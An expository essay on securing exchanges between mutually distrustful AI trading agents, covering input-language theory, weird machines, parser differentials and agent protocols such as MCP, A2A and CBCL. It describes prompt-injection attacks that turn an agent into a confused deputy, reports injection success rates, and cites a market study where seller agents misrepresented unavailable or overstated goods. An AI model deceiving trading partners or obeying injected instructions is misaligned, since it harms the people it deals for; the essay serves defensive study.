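# Minimal Verified Interfaces and Capability Security Between Agents That Do Not Trust Each Other

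## Agents, interfaces and what each one exposes

Minimal verified interfaces and capability security are two ways to let programs do business when their owners do not trust each other. A minimal interface accepts only the few kinds of message that the business needs, and a verified one comes with a mathematical proof of how it handles them. Capability security manages permissions through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource, such as a bank account, and permit its use. A program built this way can use only the resources it holds references to. Engineers worked on both approaches long before AI agents existed. The problem has become more pressing because agents now buy and sell, and a stranger can use any channel an agent opens for trade to harm its owner.

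"AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. The tools are other programs, such as a mailbox or a payment service. To choose among them, most current agents use a large language model, a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that reads text and writes a reply.

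Such systems already trade. C.H. Robinson (2026), a large freight broker, reports that its agents return price quotes in 32 seconds and process orders in 90. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that Meta told investors shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude models spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval.

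### The freight example

A buyer's agent needs 40 crates moved and would pay up to 1,500 euros. A carrier's agent would move them for as little as 1,000 euros. Neither agent sees the other's limit, which economists call a reservation price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines reservation prices as the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept.

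If they agree on a price p, the buyer gains 1,500 − p and the carrier gains p − 1,000. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses the same payoff rule for its bargaining agents. The two gains always total 500 euros, and the price determines how they are split. At 1,250 euros, each side gains 250. Without a deal both get nothing, as in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining between AI agents. A buyer's agent that refuses all messages is therefore safe from carriers, but it forgoes the 250 euros it would gain from each deal at 1,250.

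The two agents need to exchange a quote, an order and a contract. The carrier sends the price quote, and the buyer returns a signed order. The signature is a number computed from the order with a secret key, and it lets the carrier check who sent the order and that nobody altered it. The contract, in ordinary prose, covers terms that the numbers leave out, such as who pays if the crates arrive wet and how long the driver will wait at the dock.

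One shipment can involve many such channels. *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* (Roy and Das, 2026) describes a buyer's agent that calls every carrier's quotation agent in parallel. With twenty carriers, the buyer's agent reads messages from twenty agents it doesn't know.

### The basic terms

An interface is the full set of messages one agent accepts from another, together with what it does in response. Two buyers' agents that accept the same quotes have very different interfaces if one files the quotes for a human to read and the other automatically pays the cheapest carrier.

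A typed message is one whose fields have fixed kinds of value, such as a number or one item from a list. The quote fits this form easily because it consists of a price in whole euros, a pickup date and a currency from a short list. The contract does not, because its meaning is in its sentences. Experiments on bargaining agents often combine typed fields with free text. In *Who Should Know What?* each reply contains a decision from a list of legal moves, a price that is either a number or empty, and a message field that accepts any text.

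The attack surface is all the points at which an outsider's input can affect a system. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it by what an attacker can try to do at the system's boundary: enter, cause an effect, or extract data. The attack surface is usually wider than the interface with any one trading partner. The buyer's agent also reads e-mail and web pages, and the time it takes to reject an offer may reveal information even if the wording of its reply does not. The Frontier Model Forum points out that each tool an agent can use adds to both its capabilities and its exposure.

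The trusted base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. "Trusted" means that the owner must rely on these parts, not that they are reliable. According to the notes for CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley, anything outside the trusted base may misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating the security goals. Suppose the buyer's goal is never to pay more than 1,500 euros for this shipment. If the payment service itself refuses larger sums, the trusted base is that service and the hardware and software it runs on, and the goal holds even if someone deceives the language model. The model is part of the trusted base if the only safeguard is an instruction telling it not to overspend.

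Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Testing tries some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification describes. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the other programs on a computer can access. According to *Verification*, the seL4 project's account of its proofs, this kind of correctness rules out whole classes of common programming errors. But a proof covers only what the specification states. A verified quote reader could guarantee that the price field holds a whole number, and it would still accept a price of 1,490 euros if that price were wrong.

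### Four harms

The carrier's messages can harm the buyer in four ways: they can take over its software, misuse its permissions, mislead it with valid content, or get it to reveal its secrets.

A takeover starts with a programming error. Suppose the program that opens contract files reserves space for a 200-character address, and a file arrives with a 5,000-character one. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra characters can overwrite other parts of the program's memory, and a sender who chooses them carefully can take control of the program. The sender can then access everything the program could, including the bank login, the customer list and the quotes from rival carriers, so the possible loss isn't limited to the 500 euros at stake in the trade.

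An agent's permissions can be misused without a programming error. Suppose the buyer's agent is allowed to pay invoices, and the contract contains a line saying that an overdue bill should be paid to some other account. If the language model mistakes that line for an instruction (prompt injection), the agent sends the money using the buyer's valid credentials. Security engineers call a program tricked like this a confused deputy. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection with little effect on a tightly restricted agent could expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

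A valid message can still mislead, as when the carrier sends a correctly formatted, signed quote for 1,200 euros but has no truck. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of harm in a simulated second-hand market of 100 agents. The platform offered 31 typed actions and validated every call, but ten of the actions also took free text, which the platform stored without interpreting. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the test sellers' committed deals were recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or its condition overstated. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods the sellers never had. A platform could prevent some of this by reserving an item once a seller has promised it to someone, which the simulated platform deliberately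 did not do. It is much harder to see how anyone could check from the message alone that a phone listed as "like new" is in that condition, or that the carrier has a truck.

Finally, an agent can leak secrets. The buyer's most valuable secret in this trade is its limit of 1,500, because a carrier that learns it can quote 1,500 and take the whole gain. Liu (2026) measured this effect in *Faithful Delegates?* using a scripted opponent, scoring a deal exactly at the limit as 0 and the best achievable terms as 1. A careful rule-based negotiator averaged 0.70 but scored 0.00 with one added sentence stating its limit.

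The zero follows from the design, because Liu programmed the opponent to offer exactly the disclosed limit and hold there. Liu says this is harsher than today's AI negotiators tend to be, and an exchange in Anthropic's market supports him. A buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bicycle, but the seller's agent opened at about $75 and settled for $65. The more telling result is that, across 17 language models, the share of negotiations in which the model gave away its principal's limit ranged from 2% to 80%.

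Security guidance tends to sort attacks by route instead. The Frontier Model Forum lists prompt injection, gradual corruption of an agent's stored memory, and compromised tools. One route can lead to several harms. In the Forum's example, an e-mail with hidden instructions makes an agent gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker, which both misuses a permission and leaks secrets. Sorting by harm is more useful to a buyer who wants to cap losses, because it shows what there is to lose. The carrier faces the same four harms, and the number it needs to hide is 1,000.

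### Rehearsal and repetition

Human traders also get robbed, impersonated, lied to and overheard. With software, though, an attacker can prepare by copying the program and testing attacks on the copy. A swindler gets only a try or two at a human broker, who remembers the last attempt and warns colleagues.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, formalized games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before choosing a move. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) adds that one can run many copies of an AI and erase its memory, and that in a good enough simulation the agent cannot tell whether it is in the simulation or the real interaction. Researchers routinely use these abilities. Wang and colleagues saved three markets at day 30 and restarted each fifteen times, with different models and instructions.

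Copying can help honest traders too. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) give the example of a loan. Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000, which would earn a $40,000 profit for the two to split, but the robot could also keep the money. If Alice has no way to check, she refuses to lend and both get nothing. If she can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both do better. But if the robot acts partly at random and the test reveals only the odds, Bob does best with a robot that cooperates about 83% of the time, the point at which lending just breaks even for Alice. She then can't earn back the $2,000, so she again refuses to lend. Testing becomes useful again if she has some safer, less profitable way to lend. The example suggests that making an agent unpredictable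 to frustrate rehearsal also makes it harder for honest partners to check.

An attacker will often lack the buyer's exact agent. A substitute is less useful for developing attacks but is sometimes enough, and the evidence on how well attacks transfer between models is mixed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested selected attack pages tuned against one model on agents running on two others. Without further tuning, the pages compromised those agents between 84% and 95% of the time on average. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that authorize payments, found much less transfer. At levels 2 to 4 of the test, 73 multi-turn attacks obtained a forbidden transfer from at least one of 14 models. Of these, 33 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five. The web study used hand-picked attacks while the payment study counted every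 one, which probably explains part of the difference.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. The contest favored the attackers, who saw the agent's whole preceding conversation before writing their attack.

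Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports how likely a single attacker is to succeed with repeated attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, the most robust model in that comparison, the chance of success was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, it rose from 3.1% to 20.0%. Fifteen independent attempts would have given about 3% and 38%, so the attempts are not independent, presumably because attacks never work in some situations and work quickly in others.

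Even a small chance of a hijack can outweigh the gain from a trade. Suppose the buyer would gain 250 euros from the trade but lose 50,000 if its agent were hijacked. The trade is worth making only if the chance of a hijack is below 250/50,000, or 0.5%. If the Opus 5 figures carried over to freight, which nobody has shown, a carrier would be an acceptable risk if it had one attempt at a hijack, but not if it had fifteen.

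### The question

Suppose a buyer and its counterparty both want to exchange a quote, an order and a contract, and the interface between them permits this. An adversarial counterparty can send anything the interface accepts, in any order and as often as it likes. Is there a limit on the buyer's loss that is known before trading starts? Does that limit stay the same if the counterparty gets more attempts, a more accurate copy, or a better method of finding messages that work?

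The payment service that refuses to pay more than 1,500 euros for a shipment sets a limit of this kind. The limit holds however clever the carrier is, as long as the service works. But it is only partial. A carrier that never turns up can still collect the 1,500 euros, a hundred sham shipments can cost 150,000 euros unless the limit also covers the total, and the limit does not keep the amount secret.

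A low attack success rate in tests does not guarantee safety. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 behind two interfaces, taken from the safety document that Anthropic released with the model in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. In a graphical environment, where the model operates a screen, the attack had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. The choice of interface can therefore make a very large difference. But if the attempts are independent, even 200 failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, which is three times what the freight buyer in the example can accept. The results also cover only the attackers who took part. The buyer could settle for a boundary that lets the quote, the order and the contract through and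 keeps the worst case small enough to risk for 250 euros, rather than the perfect boundary that some writers claim is possible.

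## Input languages that a receiver can check completely

An attacker takes over a program by sending something its programmer did not plan for, such as the overlong address in the contract file. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) proposed treating this as a problem about formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, and the messages a program accepts form such a set. A recognizer should decide whether a message belongs to the set before any other code acts on it, and the program should discard any message that does not belong. This approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

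Sergey Bratus, one of LangSec's founders, said in *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020) that a bridge designer plans for a known range of wind speeds, whereas a parser, the code that breaks a message into its parts, has to withstand any input. Its programmer must be able to predict what it will do with every possible message, which is practical for fairly simple languages but very hard or impossible in general.

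### Five classes of message

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by how much they can express. Each class of language corresponds to a kind of machine that can recognize it, and each has a small example in the freight trade.

A quote such as `1250 EUR 2026-12-14` belongs to a regular language. A recognizer can check it from left to right for digits, a currency from a short list and a date, using a fixed amount of memory.

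A packing list is harder to check if boxes can contain smaller boxes, to any depth. The recognizer has to track which boxes are still open, so it needs a stack, a memory from which it can remove only the most recently added item. It never has to guess its next step, so the language is deterministic context-free. JSON, a nested text format in which many web services exchange data, is in this class.

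A route might list the outbound depots and then the same depots in reverse, with nothing to mark the turn, as in "Lille, Ghent, Ghent, Lille". A recognizer with only a stack has to guess where the turn comes, so the language is context-free but no longer deterministic. Writing TURN in the middle would make it deterministic again, so a small change to a format can move it into a simpler class of languages.

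A note to the driver that starts with its length, such as `11:dock gate 4`, is context-sensitive if the length has no upper limit, because the number determines how much text must follow. *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a 2026 survey by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, lists the length field among the common constructs that no context-free grammar can express.

Unrestricted languages are at the top of the hierarchy. Suppose the carrier sends a program that calculates prices, and the buyer wants to accept exactly those programs that eventually output a price. The buyer can run the program and accept it when a price appears. If nothing has appeared after a week, the buyer still can't tell whether to reject the program or keep waiting.

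| Class | Freight message | Memory the recognizer needs | Worst-case time for a message of length n | Can one method always tell whether two grammars accept the same messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Price, currency, date | A fixed amount | Proportional to n | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Nested packing list | A stack | Proportional to n | Yes |
| Context-free | Return route with no turn mark | A stack, plus guessing | Proportional to n³ | No |
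| Context-sensitive | Note with its length in front | Proportional to n | Exponential in n | No |
| Unrestricted | Program that must output a price | Unlimited | May never finish | No |

The times, from Lucas and colleagues, are for the hardest languages in each class. The driver's note is far easier, and a recognizer can check it in time proportional to its length.

The last column matters because several programs often read the same message and need to agree on it. A buyer replacing its recognizer might also want to check that the new one accepts nothing the old one refused, which means checking that the old language contains the new one. A program can always check this for regular languages, but Sassaman and colleagues point out that no general method exists even for deterministic context-free languages. Lucas and colleagues report that one can decide whether two context-free grammars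 assign the same structure to every message, even though one cannot decide whether they accept the same messages.

### What undecidability rules out

The pricing program is a case of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. The theorem covers the question of whether a parser accepts only valid quotes, so even for the simplest quote format, no tool can correctly judge every parser that someone might write by hand.

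Both results concern methods that must work on all programs. A developer can still prove one particular parser correct, or generate a parser from a grammar. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a 2016 taxonomy of input-handling mistakes by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, recommends generating the parser. The receiver can also refuse hard cases. For example, a buyer that accepts only pricing programs without loops or recursion has a decidable language, but it turns away some harmless programs. Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking even the halting problem is decidable for them. Momot and colleagues acknowledge this but add that working out the answer is often impractical.

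A rough check for an undecidable problem might well be right about most messages, but an attacker chooses the message and will look for one that the check gets wrong. This is a better argument against rough checks than the claim by Sassaman and colleagues that undecidable problems have no "80/20" engineering solution. Their claim goes too far, because it doesn't follow from the undecidability theorems.

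Even a message that is easy to recognize can carry a program. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, deliberately lets its contracts express any computation. In 2016 an attacker exploited recursion in one contract to steal a large sum from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the platform. Ethereum charged a fee for each operation, but Momot and colleagues note that the fee did not limit how complex a contract's behavior could be. A receiver therefore has to limit both the format of messages and what they can make it do.

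### Rules for the receiver

Momot and colleagues turn the theory into practical rules. The receiver should recognize the whole message before acting on any of it. The language should be as simple as the task allows, and the recognizer should be no more powerful than the language requires. All the checks should be in one place. They call the opposite habit "shotgun parsing", where programmers scatter checks through the code and hope that one will catch each bad input. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of a bad message. For example, it may have booked a loading dock for the date in a quote before finding that the price is invalid.

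They also advise against giving one field two meanings. In the protocol that synchronizes computer clocks, one field identified the key that authenticated a message, but a special value in that field meant that no authentication was required, and any sender could choose that value.

Another rule is to reject invalid messages rather than repair them, which goes against a long tradition. Jon Postel told programmers in his specification of TCP to be liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues argue that this advice helped different programs work together but left them interpreting the same input differently.

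The best evidence for the rules is a survey of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Momot and colleagues read 47 vulnerability reports from January 2015 to June 2016 and judged that following the rules would have prevented 35 of the vulnerabilities. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the library should have rejected. These are hindsight judgments by people who advocate the method, so the share is only a rough guide. Momot and colleagues did not trace any of the 47 to an input language more complex than deterministic context-free, so the survey supports checking first and rejecting bad input much more than it supports limiting the complexity of the input language.

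A simple language doesn't guarantee a good recognizer either. The Nginx web server read requests with a hand-written finite-state machine, the kind of recognizer that suits a regular language. The machine had 57 branching statements with 272 single-character cases, and auditors could not follow it. An error in how it handled a length went unnoticed for over ten years, even though engineers had already understood a very similar error in the Apache server in 2002.

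Full checking also takes time. Brady and Smith say in an abstract for the May 2026 LangSec workshop that the overhead of validating input at every function boundary deters adoption (LangSec, 2026). Their tool looks for places where a value has changed since the last check, so the program needs to check again only there.

### Heartbleed and parsers that disagree

Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, arose because the receiver accepted messages whose parts contradicted each other. Under TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, one computer can send a short piece of text along with its length, and the other sends the text back to show that the connection is alive. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the text that had arrived. If a sender overstated the length, the reply also included whatever came next in the server's memory, so an attacker could obtain passwords or secret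 keys without taking over the server. A request whose stated length exceeds that of its text is not a valid TLS message, so a recognizer that compared the two lengths would have discarded it.

Two programs can also disagree about a message even when each reads it sensibly. The standard example is X.509, the format for the certificates that tell a browser which website it has reached. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed how hard it is to validate the names in certificate requests. Suppose an attacker asks a certificate authority, a company that signs certificates, to certify a name consisting of a payment company's web address, a null character (code zero) and the attacker's own domain. The authority's software reads the whole string and signs because it ends in a domain the applicant owns. Some browsers treated the null character as the end of the string, so they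 read only the payment company's address and trusted the attacker's site. Both treatments of the null character follow common conventions for storing text. According to Momot and colleagues, the 2009 work demonstrated more than 20 such disagreements between certificate libraries.

Ali and Smith explain in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that these faults are hard to find because each component may look free of bugs when examined alone. Adding a filter in front of a weak program doesn't necessarily help, because the filter is one more parser that can disagree with the program behind it. On Android phones, for example, the code that verified an app's signature read the package differently from the code that installed the app, so an attacker could have one set of files verified and another installed. Part of the eventual fix was to use the same parser for both jobs.

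Automated testing for disagreements between parsers has improved since 2020, when Bratus told Farrow that no effective way to do it existed yet. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Applegate and Kellas presented PickleFuzzer, which tests parsers for pickle, a Python format often used to store machine-learning models. It generates pickle files and compares how Python's three built-in pickle modules read them. It found 14 new discrepancies, four of which could get a malicious file past security scanners like those used by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Such testing can't show that no disagreements remain, so a proof that two grammars match would be valuable.

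### Weird machines

After an attacker finds a parsing error, the damage depends on what the program does next. *What are Weird Machines?*, a short history of the idea, traces the term "weird machine" to a description of exploitation as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with crafted inputs. Dullien's 2017 paper, *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, defines the term exactly.

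Dullien starts from the machine the programmer meant to build, which has a set of states and a rule for how each input leads from one state to the next. The program imitates this intended machine on a real computer. The computer's own states, meaning everything in its memory together with its current place in the program, fall into three groups that don't overlap:

Q_cpu = Q_sane ∪ Q_trans ∪ Q_weird

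A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step and always leads to the proper end of that step, whatever the input. Every other state is weird. Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states, but hardware faults and errors in copying the program can also cause them.

The program usually keeps running after it enters a weird state, applying its ordinary steps to memory contents they were not designed for. Each new message sets off another step. Dullien calls the resulting computing device a weird machine. It starts in the weird state the attacker reached, takes the attacker's messages as its instructions, and halts if the computer returns to a sane or transitory state. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks a security property of the intended one. In FORCEDENTRY, a 2021 attack on iPhones,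 the attackers built a small working computer out of image-decoding operations.

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, object that the intended machine often exists only in the programmer's head, so they start from the program's source code. They count an attack as an exploit if it makes the compiled program behave in a way that no surrounding code could produce under the rules of the source language. This definition is easier to state precisely, but it excludes some attacks that most people would call exploits. In one of their examples, an attacker extracts a password written into the program by overfilling a neighboring stretch of memory. The attack doesn't count because other code could legitimately have printed the same characters.

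### One server, written twice

Dullien used the definition to compare two versions of one small server. The server stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. When a client sends a pair, the server stores it if the password is new and there is room. If the password is already stored, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the stored pair. Every message is two numbers, so the input language is very simple.

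The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guessing. A defender stores a random pair, and an attacker who sends n messages in total should have at most an n/2³² chance of learning the secret (2³² is about 4.3 billion).

Dullien then allows the attacker to stop the server once, at any moment after the defender has stored the pair, flip one bit of memory, and resume it. The attacker cannot change the seven memory cells that serve as registers, where the server does its immediate work, or the server's code, which the toy computer stores separately. Few real attackers can do this much, but a proof that holds against a strong attacker also covers weaker ones.

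The linked-list version fails. In a linked list, each entry contains the memory address of the next one. The attacker flips a bit in one of these addresses, which makes the server start reading an entry in the wrong place and treat a secret the attacker stored earlier as a password. One ordinary request then makes the server overwrite the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict, and another retrieves the defender's secret.

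The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array of 5,000 slots and searches it from the beginning each time. Dullien lists everything a single bit flip can do to it: change a stored password or secret, set either to zero, or leave two slots with the same password. He shows that in each case an attacker who could not flip bits would get at least the same outputs by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. Most of these messages fill up to 4,999 slots with dummy pairs, to reach a particular slot, and then empty them again. The flip therefore helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, and those add about 1 in 430,000 to the chance of success.

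The freight buyer is looking for this kind of limit. It holds for every strategy, however much the attacker rehearses, and rises only in proportion to the number of messages. But it covers only one flip in a very small program, and it assumes that the server is secure without the flip. The proof is also on paper, and Dullien leaves readers to check two of its lemmas against the code.

The array version only compares, stores and prints numbers, whereas the list version also uses some of them to decide where in memory to look next. The array version is safer, but its searches are slower. Both versions accept the same messages, so a simple input language is not enough to make a program unexploitable. It leaves programmers fewer chances to make the mistakes that lead to weird states, but what an attacker can do from a weird state depends on how the program is built.

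### Formats that stay complex

Many everyday formats exceed the LangSec ceiling. Lucas and colleagues classified eleven, and only two of them, JSON and web addresses, are context-free. The other nine include PNG images, ZIP archives, PDF documents and HTTP/1.1, the protocol for requesting web pages. Length fields are a common reason that formats are not context-free, and some formats also contain pointers to other places in the file. A PDF can contain JavaScript programs. If a valid PDF is one whose programs run without errors, no recognizer can always tell which PDFs are valid. A freight buyer can't redesign these formats, and refusing them all would mean losing carriers.

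One reply from the LangSec community, made by Momot and colleagues, is that designers virtually never need an input language more complex than deterministic context-free. That is plausible for new formats such as the quote and the order, and CBCL, a recently proposed language for messages between agents, stays within the limit. But the advice doesn't help a buyer who receives a PDF, since that format already exists.

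For old formats, Sassaman and colleagues point to what they call armored recognizers. Their example is Blitzableiter, which strictly checks files in Flash, a complex animation format that attackers often targeted. Another option is to accept only part of a language. Dejector, a tool Hansen and Patterson presented in 2005, takes a set of known-good database queries and cuts the database's grammar down to the rules needed to produce queries with the same structure. It uses the database's own grammar so that both parse queries the same way, but this ties it to one version of the database software.

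The survey by Lucas and colleagues suggests a third reply, which is to replace the deterministic context-free limit with a different one. Calc-regular languages extend regular expressions with length and repeat counts, and a recognizer can still check them in time proportional to the message's length. They cover ASN.1, the notation behind X.509 certificates, and PNG images apart from the checksums, which a program can verify after parsing. Tools such as EverParse generate parsers with machine-checked proofs. The objection therefore succeeds against a strict deterministic context-free limit, which excludes length fields even though they are useful and easy to check. It is much weaker against the rule of recognizing the whole message before acting on it, because a receiver can apply that rule to most of these formats, if necessary by refusing features such as scripts in PDFs.

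A receiver can easily check that the prose in the freight contract is text of up to 20,000 characters, because the set of all such texts is a regular language. But that check would accept both a sentence about wet crates and a sentence telling the buyer's agent to pay a different account, and nobody has a grammar that separates the two.

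## Typed message protocols between agents

A protocol can restrict where prose appears in a message, even though no grammar can define which sentences are safe. It can fix the message's type and most of its fields, and either confine prose to one or two places or ban it. Agent languages of the past fifty years have differed widely in how much prose they allow, and the most widely used protocols today allow a lot.

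### From pencil orders to Agent2Agent

In the 1970s, John McCarthy wanted companies' computers to order goods from each other without clerks retyping the orders. *The Common Business Communication Language* (McCarthy, 1982) proposes messages made of nested lists, in which the first item of each list determines how the receiver reads the rest. For example, `(REQUEST-QUOTE (PENCILS #2) (GROSS 100))` is a request for the price of a hundred gross of #2 pencils.

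McCarthy wanted messages to go beyond fixed forms by allowing a phrase meaning, for example, "the same stock number as last week" wherever a stock number could appear. The receiver has to look up last week's order to interpret that phrase. In the example message in *Proposal for starting work on CBCL* (McCarthy, 1984), a buyer asks whether a seller can ship 10,000 pencils by November 7, asks the price, and orders them if it is below $200.

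McCarthy found even the purchase order hard to formalize, because delivery and payment terms seemed to vary endlessly. One of his examples is a request for delivery by truck in a way that hides the item's size and model number from a competitor. The list syntax could easily hold such a term, but it was hard to decide what the language should be able to express. He set security aside because he worried that designers would end up with "a secure method of communication and nothing to say".

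KQML, a language from a US military research program, avoided his problem by separating the purpose of a message from its content. As Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, describe it, each message starts with a performative, a word such as `ask-one` or `tell` that identifies what the sender is doing. A freight buyer's query might look like this:

```
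(ask-one :receiver carrier
         :language Prolog
         :ontology freight
         :content "price(crates, 40, P)")
```

The content of a KQML message can be in any language, and KQML software ignores it except to find where it begins and ends. According to *The KQML Language*, programmers may leave out any of the reserved performatives but must follow the standard when implementing the rest.

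FIPA-ACL, a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, has a similar structure. FIPA (2002) defines 13 message parameters, requires only the performative, and leaves the receiver to interpret the content. Programmers can add parameters whose names begin with `X-`, but FIPA doesn't define their meaning. A receiver that doesn't recognize a parameter can reply that it has not understood, which is safer than guessing.

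The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. It has close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a tool has a name, a description in ordinary text, and a schema that formally defines what a request may contain. A carrier could offer its quotation service as a tool with fields for the number of crates and the pickup date. The carrier decides how strict the schema is. For a tool with no parameters, the recommended schema accepts only an empty request, but the specification also allows one that accepts any fields.

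The carrier's tool description is a bigger security weakness. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification lets the buyer's language model find and call tools on its own, so the model may read whatever the carrier has written in the description. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be in the loop.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions from the current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026. Each request now carries the protocol version and client details that the server needs to read it. The Model Context Protocol proposal that made schemas more expressive allows rules that make the requirements on one field depend on the value of another, but it also loosens the format of a tool's structured result, which can be any JSON value, including a single string of text.

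Requests now include the tool's name in a header as well as in the message body, so that a gateway in front of the server can authorize a request without reading the body. Unless the server rejects requests in which the two names differ, the gateway may approve one tool while the server runs another, much as certificate authorities and browsers read different names in the same certificate.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, is a protocol for messages between agents. Version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. A guide on the foundation's site lists four standard objects: a card describing an agent, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produces. The A2A specification lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools to each other. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* describes strict schemas for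 how agents format and route messages, but each part of a message can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The carrier could send its quote as structured data and its contract as text, but A2A doesn't define what a quote is. Like KQML, it specifies the envelope and leaves the contents to the two parties.

### CBCL and its dialects

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) takes its name and nested lists from McCarthy and adds the LangSec restriction that every message must belong to a deterministic context-free language. Its core has eight message types: `tell`, `ask`, `reply`, `hello`, `bye`, `ok`, `error` and `cancel`.

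Eight types are too few for most trades, so agents can define more. A dialect is a named set of new message types, each with a template that rewrites it into core messages. The definition of a dialect is itself a CBCL message, so one agent can teach a dialect to another, and the receiver reads the definition with the parser it already has. Before installing a dialect, the receiver checks it against three rules:

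- **No recursion.** A template cannot use itself, either directly or through other templates. The receiver rejects a dialect in which `ping` expands to `pong` and `pong` expands to `ping`.
- **Resource limits.** Each dialect declares its own limits, which cannot exceed 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and 1,000 milliseconds of verification.
- **No redefinition of the core.** A dialect cannot change what `tell` or any of the other seven types means.

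Adding vocabulary could still push the language out of its class, because the union of two deterministic context-free languages is not always deterministic context-free. Suppose that messages in two dialects list all the crates first, followed by one label per crate in the first dialect and two per crate in the second. A deterministic recognizer with a stack can check either dialect alone. If it has to accept both and nothing in the message marks the dialect, it cannot determine when it reaches the labels whether to remove a crate from the stack after every label or after every second one.

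CBCL requires each dialect message to begin with `lang` and the dialect's name, which determines the grammar the recognizer uses for the rest of the message. The core language is deterministic context-free, and installing a dialect preserves that property, so it holds after any finite number of installations. This argument requires every dialect an agent installs to have a different name. Separately, the rules on recursion and resources ensure that template expansion always finishes within known limits.

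This argument improves on an earlier one in *CBCL*, a draft internet standard (O'Connor, 2025). The earlier argument relied partly on the false claim that substituting deterministic context-free languages into one another always gives another deterministic context-free language.

O'Connor checked the new argument in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, as part of a set of 176 fully proved theorems. Fifty concern staying in the language class. Others show that the parser accepts exactly the messages the formal grammar allows and always finishes. Lean also produced a working parser from the proofs.

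The published timings are for a different program, a faster Rust version of about 11,000 lines. On an Apple M4 chip, it parses a simple `tell` in 78 nanoseconds and takes it through the whole pipeline in 386, so a million such messages would take about 0.4 seconds. It checks and accepts a dialect definition in about a microsecond. At these speeds, the time spent checking is no reason to skip it. But O'Connor did not prove the Rust version correct, and only tested its output against that of the Lean parser.

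### The freight order

In CBCL, the buyer's order for 40 crates could look like this, with SIGNATURE standing for the buyer's signature:

```
(signed SIGNATURE
  (tell @carrier
    (order (crates 40)
           (price 1250)
           (currency EUR)
           (pickup "2026-12-14")
           (note "Use dock gate 4"))))
```

None of the eight core types is an order, so the buyer has to put it inside a `tell`, which only conveys information. If both sides install a freight dialect that defines `place-order`, the buyer can send the main fields in a shorter form:

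```
(lang freight (place-order 40 1250 EUR "2026-12-14"))
```

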